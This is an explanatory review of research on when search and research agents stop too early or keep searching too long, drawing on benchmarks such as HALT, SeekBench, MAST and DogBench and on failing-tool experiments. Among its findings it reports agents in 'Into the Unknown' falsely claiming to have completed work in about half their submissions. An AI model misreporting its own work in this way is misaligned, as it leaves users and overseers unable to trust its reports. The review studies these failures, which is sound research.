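The claims in the table already contain the answers, which a real agent wouldn't have. Roh and Han call such claims "gold" and build them from the benchmarks' notes on which facts support each answer. In realistic use, a 3-billion-parameter model writes the claims from the question alone before the search starts. It might write "the birth year of the museum's architect", or fill in a wrong name.

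### What HALT found

Roh and Han tested HALT with two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the multi-hop benchmarks HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with a small pool of passages containing the evidence, and the agent could run up to eight rounds of search.

| Benchmark | Rounds saved on the 3B agent, gold claims | Rounds saved on the 3B agent, generated claims | Questions where the 7B agent stopped without full coverage |
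|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 17% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | 51% |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | 79% |

The 3B agent searched too long, using its whole budget on 78% to 88% of questions. HALT shortened these runs with little effect on accuracy. With gold claims, exact match rose by 1.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.3 on MuSiQue, and fell by 0.9 on HotpotQA. With generated claims, no score changed by more than 0.3 points. HALT processed more tokens overall because of the text its verifier reads, but it saved time because models process input faster than they generate output. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47 seconds to 31 with gold claims and to 41 with generated claims.

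The 7B agent, by contrast, nearly always stopped by itself, often before every claim had a MATCH. Roh and Han took the 511 HotpotQA questions where it stopped before that point and forced it to keep searching until every claim had a MATCH or it ran out of rounds. Exact match on these questions rose from 0.162 to 0.323.

Most of that gain came from searching longer. Using the full budget on all of these questions gave 0.311, so stopping at full coverage was slightly better, and it took fewer searches. Questions that reached coverage gained 26.2 points, while the rest gained 2.7. Coverage may explain this difference, but the questions that reached it may also have had evidence that was easier to find.

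The rates of early stopping also depend on HALT's own verifier. Its training data labeled only the sentence the benchmark marked as evidence as MATCH, and labeled other sentences on the same page as PARTIAL. The verifier may therefore reject a different sentence that states the same fact, which would make early stopping look more common than it was.

Roh and Han ran several controls to test whether the verifier compares claims with evidence. With the right claims, HALT stopped 67.6% of the 3B agent's HotpotQA runs. When they shuffled the words in the retrieved text, the rate fell to 7.7%, so the verifier wasn't just matching vocabulary. When they used claims from a different question, the rate also fell sharply, but the check still approved 19.6% of runs against the wrong claims.

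Roh and Han also asked the untuned 3B model directly whether the evidence was enough. On HotpotQA, using this single verdict to decide when to stop cut rounds by 28%, compared with 18% for HALT with generated claims. But the loop often stopped too early, and its answers overlapped less with the reference answers. FLARE cut searching on HotpotQA by 79%, but its exact-match score fell by 6.3 points.

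HALT compares less favorably with a fixed limit on rounds, which gave much of the benefit of a realistic coverage check in these tests. On 2WikiMultihopQA, stopping every run after three rounds gave an exact match of 18.4%, while HALT with generated claims scored 18.5% and used an average of 4.6 rounds. On HotpotQA, HALT scored about one point higher than the three-round limit, again with more searching.

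### Where the coverage check fails

HALT depends on its list of claims, and generated lists are often wrong. Roh and Han measured how well the entities in the generated claims matched those in the gold claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.70 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.46 on HotpotQA. When none of the entities matched, HALT never stopped a run, so these lists led to wasted searches but not early stops. An incomplete list is more dangerous because HALT could stop before finding a fact that the list leaves out.

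HALT also rarely stopped the agent when it searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small pool. On HotpotQA, it stopped only 6.4% of runs even with gold claims. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, it stopped three runs (2.4%) with generated claims. The check saved almost nothing, although continuing was frequently reasonable because searches often failed to find the evidence.

A rare MATCH can still be informative. On the 6.4% of HotpotQA questions where HALT fired, 39.1% of answers were correct, compared with 10.9% overall. A harness could use full coverage to mark which answers to trust more. On the other questions, HALT does not stop the search, which Roh and Han describe as abstaining. The agent still gives an answer when it stops by itself or runs out of budget.

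All of these agents were small, and Roh and Han didn't test frontier models.

### Estimating how much is missing

For a broad topic, an agent may not be able to list every fact it needs, but it could estimate how much of the relevant material it has found. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 survey papers on machine learning. The agent sees only a document's abstract and writes up to 100 queries to find the hidden passages. Without hints about what was missing, the best completeness, or share of passages found, was 42.5% on Wikipedia and 29.2% on the surveys.

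On Wikipedia, Qwen3-235B found 41.0% of passages when it saw a list of those it had already retrieved, but 57.6% when it saw the article's outline with the missing passages marked. A real agent has no such outline, but the result suggests that knowing what is missing leads to better queries.

Kim and colleagues then gave models random selections of passages from a document and asked what fraction of it they had. Four of the six models were less accurate than if they had answered with the average fraction every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported that a selection was nearly complete when it contained very little of the document. The models were older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

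To make these estimates usable, Kim and colleagues applied conformal calibration, which measures a model's past errors and turns each new estimate into a range. For Wikipedia, the method works as follows:

1. Take 297 collections whose true completeness is known, and ask the model to estimate each one.
2. Record the size of each error. An estimate of 0.8 for a collection that is 0.5 complete has an error of 0.3.
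3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 269th, which is 90% of 298, rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new collection, report the range from the estimate minus *q* to the estimate plus *q*.

The total is 298 because it counts the new collection along with the other 297. If the new collection comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. The chance that its error is no larger than the 269th is at least 269/298, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model estimates badly, but bad estimates make the range wide.

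A loop could use the bottom of the range as its stopping test. If a user wanted at least 80% completeness, the agent would search until its estimate minus *q* reached 0.8. But on Wikipedia *q* was 0.38 for the best model, GPT-oss-120b, and 0.74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even if GPT-oss-120b reported that it had found everything, the bottom of the range would be 0.62, so the agent would never pass the test and would always use its whole budget.

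The 90% guarantee may also fail in a live loop. Kim and colleagues calibrated on random selections of passages, whereas a real agent tends to find the easy ones first. The guarantee is also an average over all collections. A loop checks repeatedly and stops at the first high estimate, so it is more likely to stop on an overestimate. Kim and colleagues tested the method only on fixed collections and left live stopping to future work.

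### Questions without a list of required facts

SeekerGym can measure completeness because a finished document defines what counts as complete. Many research questions have no such document. For example, a good report on how the Guggenheim Museum Bilbao changed the city might cover tourism, jobs, house prices and the views of local artists, but another good report could cover different topics. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) notes that such tasks have no single correct answer or route to one. If their scope is too broad, the research has no natural end, and if it is too narrow, the task becomes a checklist.

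Benchmark makers can avoid this problem by choosing the required content in advance. *DRBench Pro* (2026) builds each question from a section of a knowledge graph, then gives the finished report separate scores for how many directions it covers and how far it follows each one. A live agent has no such graph to compare its evidence with.

A loop can write its own list of objectives and check its evidence against each one. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that turns a request into an outline, reviews the outline and treats its parts as objectives. The agents keep collecting information on each objective until the evidence meets set conditions for sufficiency. Choubey and colleagues report that the system did best overall against competing research agents on an internal sales task and a public benchmark, and that explicit conditions reduced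 premature stopping.

But the agent can't check for a topic that its outline leaves out. The prompt in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) lets the agent stop when it has fulfilled its research plan, has "sufficient and consistent coverage" of the core tasks, or has good reason to believe it can't proceed. The model judges whether it has met any of these conditions. If its plan for the Bilbao question left out house prices, the agent could fulfil the plan and stop without looking for them.

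## How often do agents stop too early?

Published rates of early stopping range from about 6% to nearly 80%. Agents differ, but much of the spread comes from studies defining "too early" differently and using different denominators to calculate the percentage.

### Three definitions

A goal-based definition compares the result with the task. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define premature termination as an agent stopping before it has fully completed the task. They list two opposite faults separately: carrying on after the task is complete and repeating steps for no reason. Anyone applying this definition has to know what a complete result looks like.

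Stopping too early can be defined by unfinished work alone. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) record every piece of work that agents pass to each other and which agent deals with it. An agent has stopped too early if it submits a final answer before all of that work has fed into it. A program can check this during a run without understanding the task. In one run with 20 agents sharing a counting task, the check caught four early submissions. The nearest equivalent in a plan-and-execute loop is a planned step that hasn't run.

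Under an evidence-based definition, an agent stops too early if it answers without enough evidence. The table applies all three definitions to four invented runs on the architects question, whose correct answer is 11.

| Run | Goal unmet? | Work left over? | Evidence insufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both architects, then answers 11 from memory with two planned searches unrun | no | yes | yes |
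| Runs all four searches, doesn't find Gehry's birth year, answers 11 from memory | no | no | yes |
| Finds all four facts on the first page and answers 11 with three planned searches unrun | no | yes | no |
| Completes a plan that left out Gehry's birth year and guesses 10 | yes | no | yes |

The rate of early stopping is 25% by the first definition, 50% by the second and 75% by the third. The goal-based rate doesn't count runs in which the agent stops early but answers correctly from memory. The structural rate depends on the plan, so it doesn't count a missing step if the planner forgot it too, and it counts an agent that sensibly skips a planned step as stopping early.

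### Answers without good evidence

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, used an evidence-based definition of stopping too early. Three experts labelled 190 runs, with more than 1,800 steps, for the paper's benchmark, SeekBench. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini, whose agreement with the experts was 0.73, then labelled 28,493 more runs.

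Those runs covered seven question sets. Answering a question from Natural Questions, TriviaQA or PopQA mostly takes one fact, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle questions take several. All the agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues tested it with a plain prompt, with a few-shot prompt containing worked examples, and in four versions that other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train to search.

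After each search, the judge decided whether the results were sufficient to answer the search query and whether they were clear, meaning they dealt with a single subject. Evidence was "good" if it passed both tests. An agent stopped too early if it answered before any of its searches had returned good evidence.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but never answered |
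|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| All four trained agents | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Training greatly reduced early answers, but Search-R1, which had the lowest rate of early answers, often failed to answer at all. A combined error score, which also counts every turn on which an agent has good evidence and doesn't answer, fell only from 0.329 with the plain prompt to 0.309 after training.

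When the trained agents had good evidence, 31.6% of their answers were correct, compared with 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. More searching might not have closed this gap, because questions whose evidence is hard to find are probably harder in other ways too. Shao and colleagues had also removed questions that agents could answer correctly without searching, which kept memorised answers out of the test and probably lowered the 8.4% figure.

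More than two-thirds of the answers were wrong even with good evidence. One likely reason is that the judge compared each set of results with the search query, not the user's whole question. A search for "architect of the Sydney Opera House" that returned Jørn Utzon's name would count as good evidence. The agent could then answer the architects question with three facts missing, and SeekBench wouldn't record an early stop. A 7-billion-parameter agent stopped too early on 51% to 79% of questions by HALT's stricter test of full coverage.

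The judge may also have made early stopping look more common than it was. It assessed each search separately, so it might never have counted facts as good evidence if they were sufficient only when combined across searches. It might also have marked a page as unclear because the page named both Utzon and Peter Hall. The 35.3% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

### 35.3% or 76.5%?

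An appendix to the same paper reports a much higher rate, with the trained agents answering before they reached sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. This number accompanies a graph of when agents answer, which has separate lines for runs that have and haven't yet reached good evidence. Shao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 76.5% or why it differs from the 35.3%.

The two figures can't be the same measurement. None of the four trained agents answered early in more than 46.1% of runs, so their average can't be 76.5%. The 76.5% figure may be a share of something other than all runs, but the paper doesn't say what.

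The later *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) still cites 76.5% and doesn't mention 35.3%. The lower figure is better to use because it has a stated definition and a breakdown by agent.

### Plans with little evidence behind them

SeekBench also measured grounding, the share of an agent's reasoning steps that are supported by retrieved evidence. The few-shot agent scored highest, at 27%, ahead of all four trained agents. Training improved the agents' decisions about when to answer but did not make their reasoning better supported.

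Agents were best at summarising search results, where Search-R1 grounded 63% of its steps and ASearcher 56%. A replanner has to form plans and assess what it knows, and agents did poorly at both. They were weakest at forming plans, where every agent scored below 20%. The best score for assessing what they knew was 28%, from the few-shot agent.

The labelling rule partly explains the low score for plans. A step counted as grounded only if it made factual claims and the evidence supported all of them. "Next I'll search for Gehry's birth year" makes no factual claim, so it would count as ungrounded even though it's a good plan.

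One of the paper's examples is also debatable. A user asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, and the agent found a page saying Jack Dee won the first series in 2001. The agent wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched again and eventually answered "Jack Dee", which the benchmark marked correct. Shao and colleagues describe the extra searches as unnecessary, but Channel 5 didn't take over the programme until 2011, so the agent had good reason to check.

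Some wrong answers came from poor use of evidence the agent had already found. Shao and colleagues gave Search-R1 the evidence collected by the plain-prompt agent and had it write the answers without searching. The answers' overlap with the reference answers rose by 3.5 points.

### Early stopping as a share of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways in which systems of several agents fail. They developed it by studying seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives the rate for each failure, including these:

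| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Premature termination | 6.2% |

The 14 rates add up to 100%, so they are shares of all failures found, not of runs. If each run contained two failures on average, premature termination would affect about 12% of runs.

MAST's 6.2% figure for premature termination probably also leaves out some early stops. An agent that wrongly approves its unfinished work and then stops has both verified incorrectly and terminated prematurely, but an annotator may record only the incorrect verification. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which adapts MAST to single agents, combines premature termination and unawareness of termination conditions into one category. In MAST's figures, that category would account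 for 18.6% of failures, three times the share for premature termination alone.

Systems also vary widely around the average. According to Buteau's *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, AppWorld often stops too early, while OpenManus tends to repeat steps. The systems' overall failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but these rates aren't comparable because the systems ran on different benchmarks.

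The shares also depend on which list of failure types is used. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub were of types with no counterpart in MAST. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking work as agents hand it over, leaves out the rates for individual failure types because the figures in the latest revision of MAST differ from those in earlier drafts.

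In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to ReAct agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Their overall percentages, including 6.2% for premature termination, are nearly identical to the original MAST figures. They are probably the same figures, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

The study's comparison of failed and successful runs suggests that incorrect verification is a bigger problem than step repetition, the most common failure. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some difference is inevitable, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has usually failed to check it properly. Step repetition differed much less between failed and successful runs, appearing in 71% of Gemini's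 failed runs and 59% of its successful ones.

Jha and colleagues also found that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases. One of the three causes they identify is that agents decide too soon that they have found the fault and skip the remaining steps. The agents seldom ignored evidence they had retrieved, and far more often failed to retrieve the evidence that would have identified the fault.

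*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used MAST on more than 1,600 failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. The most common failures were ignoring the stronger model's advice and verifying work incorrectly. The study labelled only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents made the same mistakes and still succeeded.

### Under-searching by newer models

DogBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that repeats the 76.5% figure, also tests whether agents using stronger models can keep software documentation up to date. Each agent receives a project's files and either a code change or a report of missing documentation, and must edit the documentation or decide that no edit is necessary. The seven agents included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max, and the best scored 47.3 out of 100.

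An audit of 1,267 edits traced their faults to the agents' actions. In 33.1% of cases, the agent made a plausible assumption instead of checking decisive evidence. In 30.1%, it stopped searching at the first page that seemed suitable to edit, leaving other affected pages out of date. An edit could have both faults, so between 33% and 63% had at least one.

These rates pool all seven agents, so they don't show which models searched too little. The agents could search only the project's files, not the internet. Two of the authors work for Promptless, which sells documentation agents.

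The agents didn't work harder on more difficult tasks. The correlation between a task's difficulty and an agent's effort was about 0.03, whether Liu and colleagues measured effort in tokens, steps or tool calls. Agents that stopped investigating early didn't always have short runs, because they could then spend a long time writing and revising. A harness that measures only the length of a run would miss these cases.

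*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on open scientific research problems. Nine agents worked on 15 papers each, producing 135 submissions. In 68 of these, the agent falsely claimed to have completed some piece of work. The required files or records were inadequate in 128.

By a strict goal-based definition, 95% of the submissions came too early, and half contained false claims of completion. The 95% figure overstates early stopping because some submissions lacked records that an agent can't supply by working longer, such as a plan written before the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra met every integrity requirement on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while six of the nine agents didn't do so on any paper.

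An agent can also stop early without claiming success, as GPT-5.4 did when it gave up on PlanBench-XL questions that still had a valid route.

### Six days and $3,000

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more time and money. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on model calls and a separate allowance for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

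They rejected both, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The first agent had used just over a third of its $3,000 and the second about 40%. Both agents could check their spending at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left.

Both agents stopped exploring long before their runs ended. In the personas run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other run, the agent tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper reporting a negative result. The task gave it no way to abstain, which may have encouraged this.

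An agent that stops with money unspent hasn't necessarily stopped too early. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced a longer paper with the same flaws, because the reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, not the amount of work. The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

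In a rerun of the second question, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again produced a weak paper. But this harness restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money remaining, so we can't tell from the rerun whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped early by itself. According to a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test of training small models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

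In the Claude runs, the agents stopped for reasons other than thinking their papers were good enough. They could use a separate model call to review each draft as a conference referee would, and in fifteen rounds of revision, none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

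## Why do agents stop at the wrong time even when they judge the evidence correctly?

An agent that can't tell good results from bad ones is likely to stop at the wrong time, but good judgment may not be enough to prevent this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents nearly always recognised that the results were useless, yet most kept searching until their budget ran out.

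### A search tool that fails on purpose

The questions came from HotpotQA and needed two facts each. The agent ran in a ReAct loop, without a separate planner or replanner. It searched ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. It could take at most eight actions, including submitting the answer. Running out of actions before answering scored the same as a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran each question under six conditions that varied when the tool failed. For each failure, the harness replaced the tool's result with a paragraph about another question. The tool always worked in one condition and never worked in another. In three more it failed once, twice or three times and then recovered, and in the last it failed from the third result on. An agent that gives up at the first useless result does badly when the tool recovers, but if it never gives up, it wastes its whole budget when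 the tool keeps failing.

The researchers recorded the agent's judgment, expectation and action separately. To get the judgment, they copied the conversation, asked the agent whether the last result was useful, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the run. To get the expectation, they used another copy to have the agent estimate its chance of success if it answered now and if it kept searching. The action was whatever the agent did next in the real run.

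### Telling evidence apart from the clock

Success rates can't show why an agent stopped. Suppose one agent always answers at its sixth action, and another answers after five useless results in a row. If the tool never works, both answer from memory at their sixth action and can score the same. They behave differently only if one of the earlier searches finds something. The first agent then still answers at its sixth action, but the second restarts its count and keeps searching.

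Zhang and colleagues therefore compare decisions made at the same step. Their time-matched contrast, Δ, is how often the agent answers when it has judged every result so far useless, minus how often it answers when it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The table gives Δ for four invented agents that have each seen five results.

| Invented agent | Answers if all five results were useless | Answers if only the second was useful | Δ |
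|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at its sixth action | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always waits for its last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Answers at its sixth action if any result was useful | 0% | 100% | −1 |

A negative value may be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has a better reason to answer. The measured values combine decisions after three to six results and leave out the last action. The five-in-a-row rule can't apply after three or four results, so a simulated agent that followed it scored only +0.38.

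### Five useless results and still searching

The seven agents used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1. When the tool never worked, every agent with recorded judgments called 97% to 100% of the tool's results useless. Four of the models weren't simply calling everything useless, because when they first found a paragraph with a needed fact, they called it useful 77% to 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, and Search-R1 called 89% of all genuine results useless.

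These judgments rarely led to an answer. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered on one question out of 292. Δ was slightly negative for all four general open models, between −0.11 and −0.02. Since answering after useful evidence could also make Δ negative, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of useless results separately. In the three smaller models, each further useless result should have raised the chance of answering but lowered it by one or two percentage points.

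More searching didn't help either. If the three smaller models had answered after the fifth useless result, they would have succeeded 15% to 17% of the time. They actually succeeded at most 7% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 such questions on its own, but got 114 right when the harness forced it to answer.

Those 114 answers came from the model's memory, because the tool had supplied nothing. The scoring also didn't penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, 114 right answers and 170 wrong ones would lose 56 points, and reporting that the search had failed would be better. The experiment is good evidence that these agents should have stopped searching, but much weaker evidence that they should have answered.

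### Is the judgment distorted?

In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the agent's judgment, arguing that a model is less objective about search results when its own query produced them. They call this inertia bias. In their test, models received results that three annotators had all labelled irrelevant, so the right next step was to search again rather than open a page. One version showed the model that it had run the search itself, and the other presented the same results as outside information.

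When a new search was the right choice, GPT-4.1 chose it in 20.4% of cases if the previous search was its own and 59.2% if it wasn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 66.1% and 87.4% of cases. Part of this difference comes from a general tendency to open pages after their own searches. When a page was worth opening, GPT-4.1 was right more often with its own search (97.6%) than with another's (85.7%). With both kinds of case weighted equally, its accuracy was 59.0% with its own search and 72.4% with another's.

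But the test records only the next action, so it can't distinguish a model that misjudged an irrelevant page from one that judged it correctly and opened it anyway. An appendix to *From Inertia to Objectivity* describes models selecting pages they had already recognised as irrelevant. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the models could see their own searches when they answered the question about usefulness, and they were still nearly always right.

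Unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot, but Zhang and colleagues also tested pages on the right topic with the supporting facts removed. The four general open models judged these pages useless 76% to 97% of the time, and after five such judgments in a row they answered on 5% to 21% of questions. Misjudgment may therefore explain some wasted searches on the real web, where bad results often look relevant, but it can't explain why an agent judges a result useless and then searches the same source again.

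The retrieved text may also encourage more searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Moving from current Wikipedia to a noisy web collection raised the average cost of a correct response by a factor of 3.6. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of retrieved documents gave any sign that no answer existed. Models declined to answer at least 89% of the time when all the documents gave such a sign and at most 20% of the time when none did, although the questions with clear signs may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. An agent could easily take the absence of these signs as a reason to search more.

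### Overrated searches and lost counts

An agent might know that its results are useless and still keep searching because it expects the next search to work. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* attributes early stopping to the opposite error, in which agents underestimate the value of more information. Zhang and colleagues collected models' estimates of their chances of success, and the errors differed between models. When the tool kept failing, Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered now, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated them.

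The models often didn't act on these estimates. Answering was the better choice at 595 decision points according to Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates, but it answered at 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. The estimates a model gives when asked may not drive its behaviour, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from judgments.

Another possibility is that agents judge each result correctly but lose count. To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote the judgment and the running count into the conversation at every step, and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three smaller models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop, with Δ between −0.24 and −0.14. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, but because it stopped early regardless of the evidence.

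### The same gap in other decisions

The gap between judgment and action also appears when a model decides whether to use a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if a model failed a problem at least once in ten attempts without it. The four models they tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator when it didn't need to, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to use it when it should have.

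Cheng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed the tool. In the two models they traced in detail, the classifier was right in most cases where the model chose wrongly. Forcing the models to follow the classifier cut wrong choices by 35% to 77% on new problems. However, a classifier can pick up signs of difficulty that the model never uses, so these results may not show that the model knew whether it needed the tool.

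Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, found a similar mismatch in a much smaller experiment. A DeepSeek model had to open a door, and its prompt listed the only key that worked. The model could inspect the key first, but this would only repeat what the prompt said. It made this needless check in 14 of 48 sessions, and in three of those it had already named the right key. When a short exchange about penguins came before the same task, it never made the check. The model opened the door every time in both conditions, so the difference didn't show up in its success rate. A decision to check or search can evidently depend on things unrelated to the evidence.

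### How prompts move the error

The agents may have kept searching because nobody had told them they could stop. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence allowing them to answer from their own knowledge. This barely changed Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-8B began to give up too soon. With a tool that recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Its success rate rose from 0.7% to 20.0% with a tool that never worked, but fell from 50.0% to 36.7% with the tool that recovered.

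Next, the researchers also told agents that they had eight actions, that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and how many actions remained. When the tool never worked, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. With a limit of 16, the typical answer came on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. The number of tool calls roughly doubled, but success with the failing tool didn't improve. Stating the limit still raised overall success because it prevented some premature answers.

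An agent that doesn't know its budget may make little use of a larger one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro in a ReAct loop averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100.

Instructing the models in the prompt to stop after five useless results helped only partly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the instruction to some extent (Δ of +0.09 and +0.08), but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgments.

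Telling the models that they would earn one point for a correct answer and lose 0.05 for each call had mixed effects. The smaller models still continued until the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B based its decision to stop partly on its judgments of the evidence. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly reports that agents fail to explore optimally even in simple settings, whether developers prompt them or train them with reinforcement learning.

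Claude Haiku 4.5 responded differently to the price, answering almost every question regardless of the evidence. It reached 66.3% success on 200 questions, compared with 61.1% when the harness enforced the stopping rule. Its earlier runs had more formatting failures, which may account for part of the lead. Still, a developer who cares only about right answers and cost might reasonably choose the price over the enforced rule. Stopping on the evidence matters more when users need to know whether the evidence supports an answer.

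Agents might also stay with a failing tool because they have no alternative. When Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search that always worked, Qwen3-32B switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after a single useless result. So the Qwen models may have persisted in the main test partly because they had nowhere else to search. Llama-3.1-8B switched on only 17% of questions and succeeded on 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

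Prompts that encourage agents to decline can also lower their accuracy on answerable questions. When Xie and colleagues added examples of declining to the prompt, models correctly declined 63.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

### Letting the harness stop the search

Since prompts didn't reliably get agents to act on their judgments, Zhang and colleagues moved that step into the harness. The harness has the model judge whether each result is useful. After five useless results in a row, it removes the search tools for one turn and prompts the agent to submit an answer. The table shows average success over the six conditions.

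| Agent | No help | Told its budget | Enforced rule | Budget and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | not tested | 59.8% | not tested |

The rule improved every agent in the table, raising Δ to between +0.33 and +0.40, but this was inevitable because the harness made the decision. Most of the open models still answered at the sixth action when the budget doubled, which is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. It usually answered after a single useless result, before the rule could apply, which is why it benefited so much from also knowing its budget.

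Only part of the gain came from good judgment. Zhang and colleagues also ran the rule with random judgments in place of the models' own, keeping the share of "useless" verdicts the same. The random judgments produced about three quarters of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B and about half for Llama-3.1-8B, but only a fifth for Qwen3-8B. For the first two models, a large part of the benefit therefore came from being made to stop at all. A simple program that labeled a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the models' own judgments.

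The rule needs three to five extra model calls per question to collect the judgments. A keyword search of the agent's own written reasoning can replace these calls, with almost no loss for Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models. The search doesn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes down a judgment.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. Its judgments were mostly missing from the saved data, so Zhang and colleagues compared runs where the tool failed from the start with runs where it failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start. The enforced rule intervened on 65 of its 100 questions with a tool that never worked. Without the rule, Sonnet 5 used up its budget on 29 of those 65, while Claude Haiku 4.5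 did so on 282 of 284.

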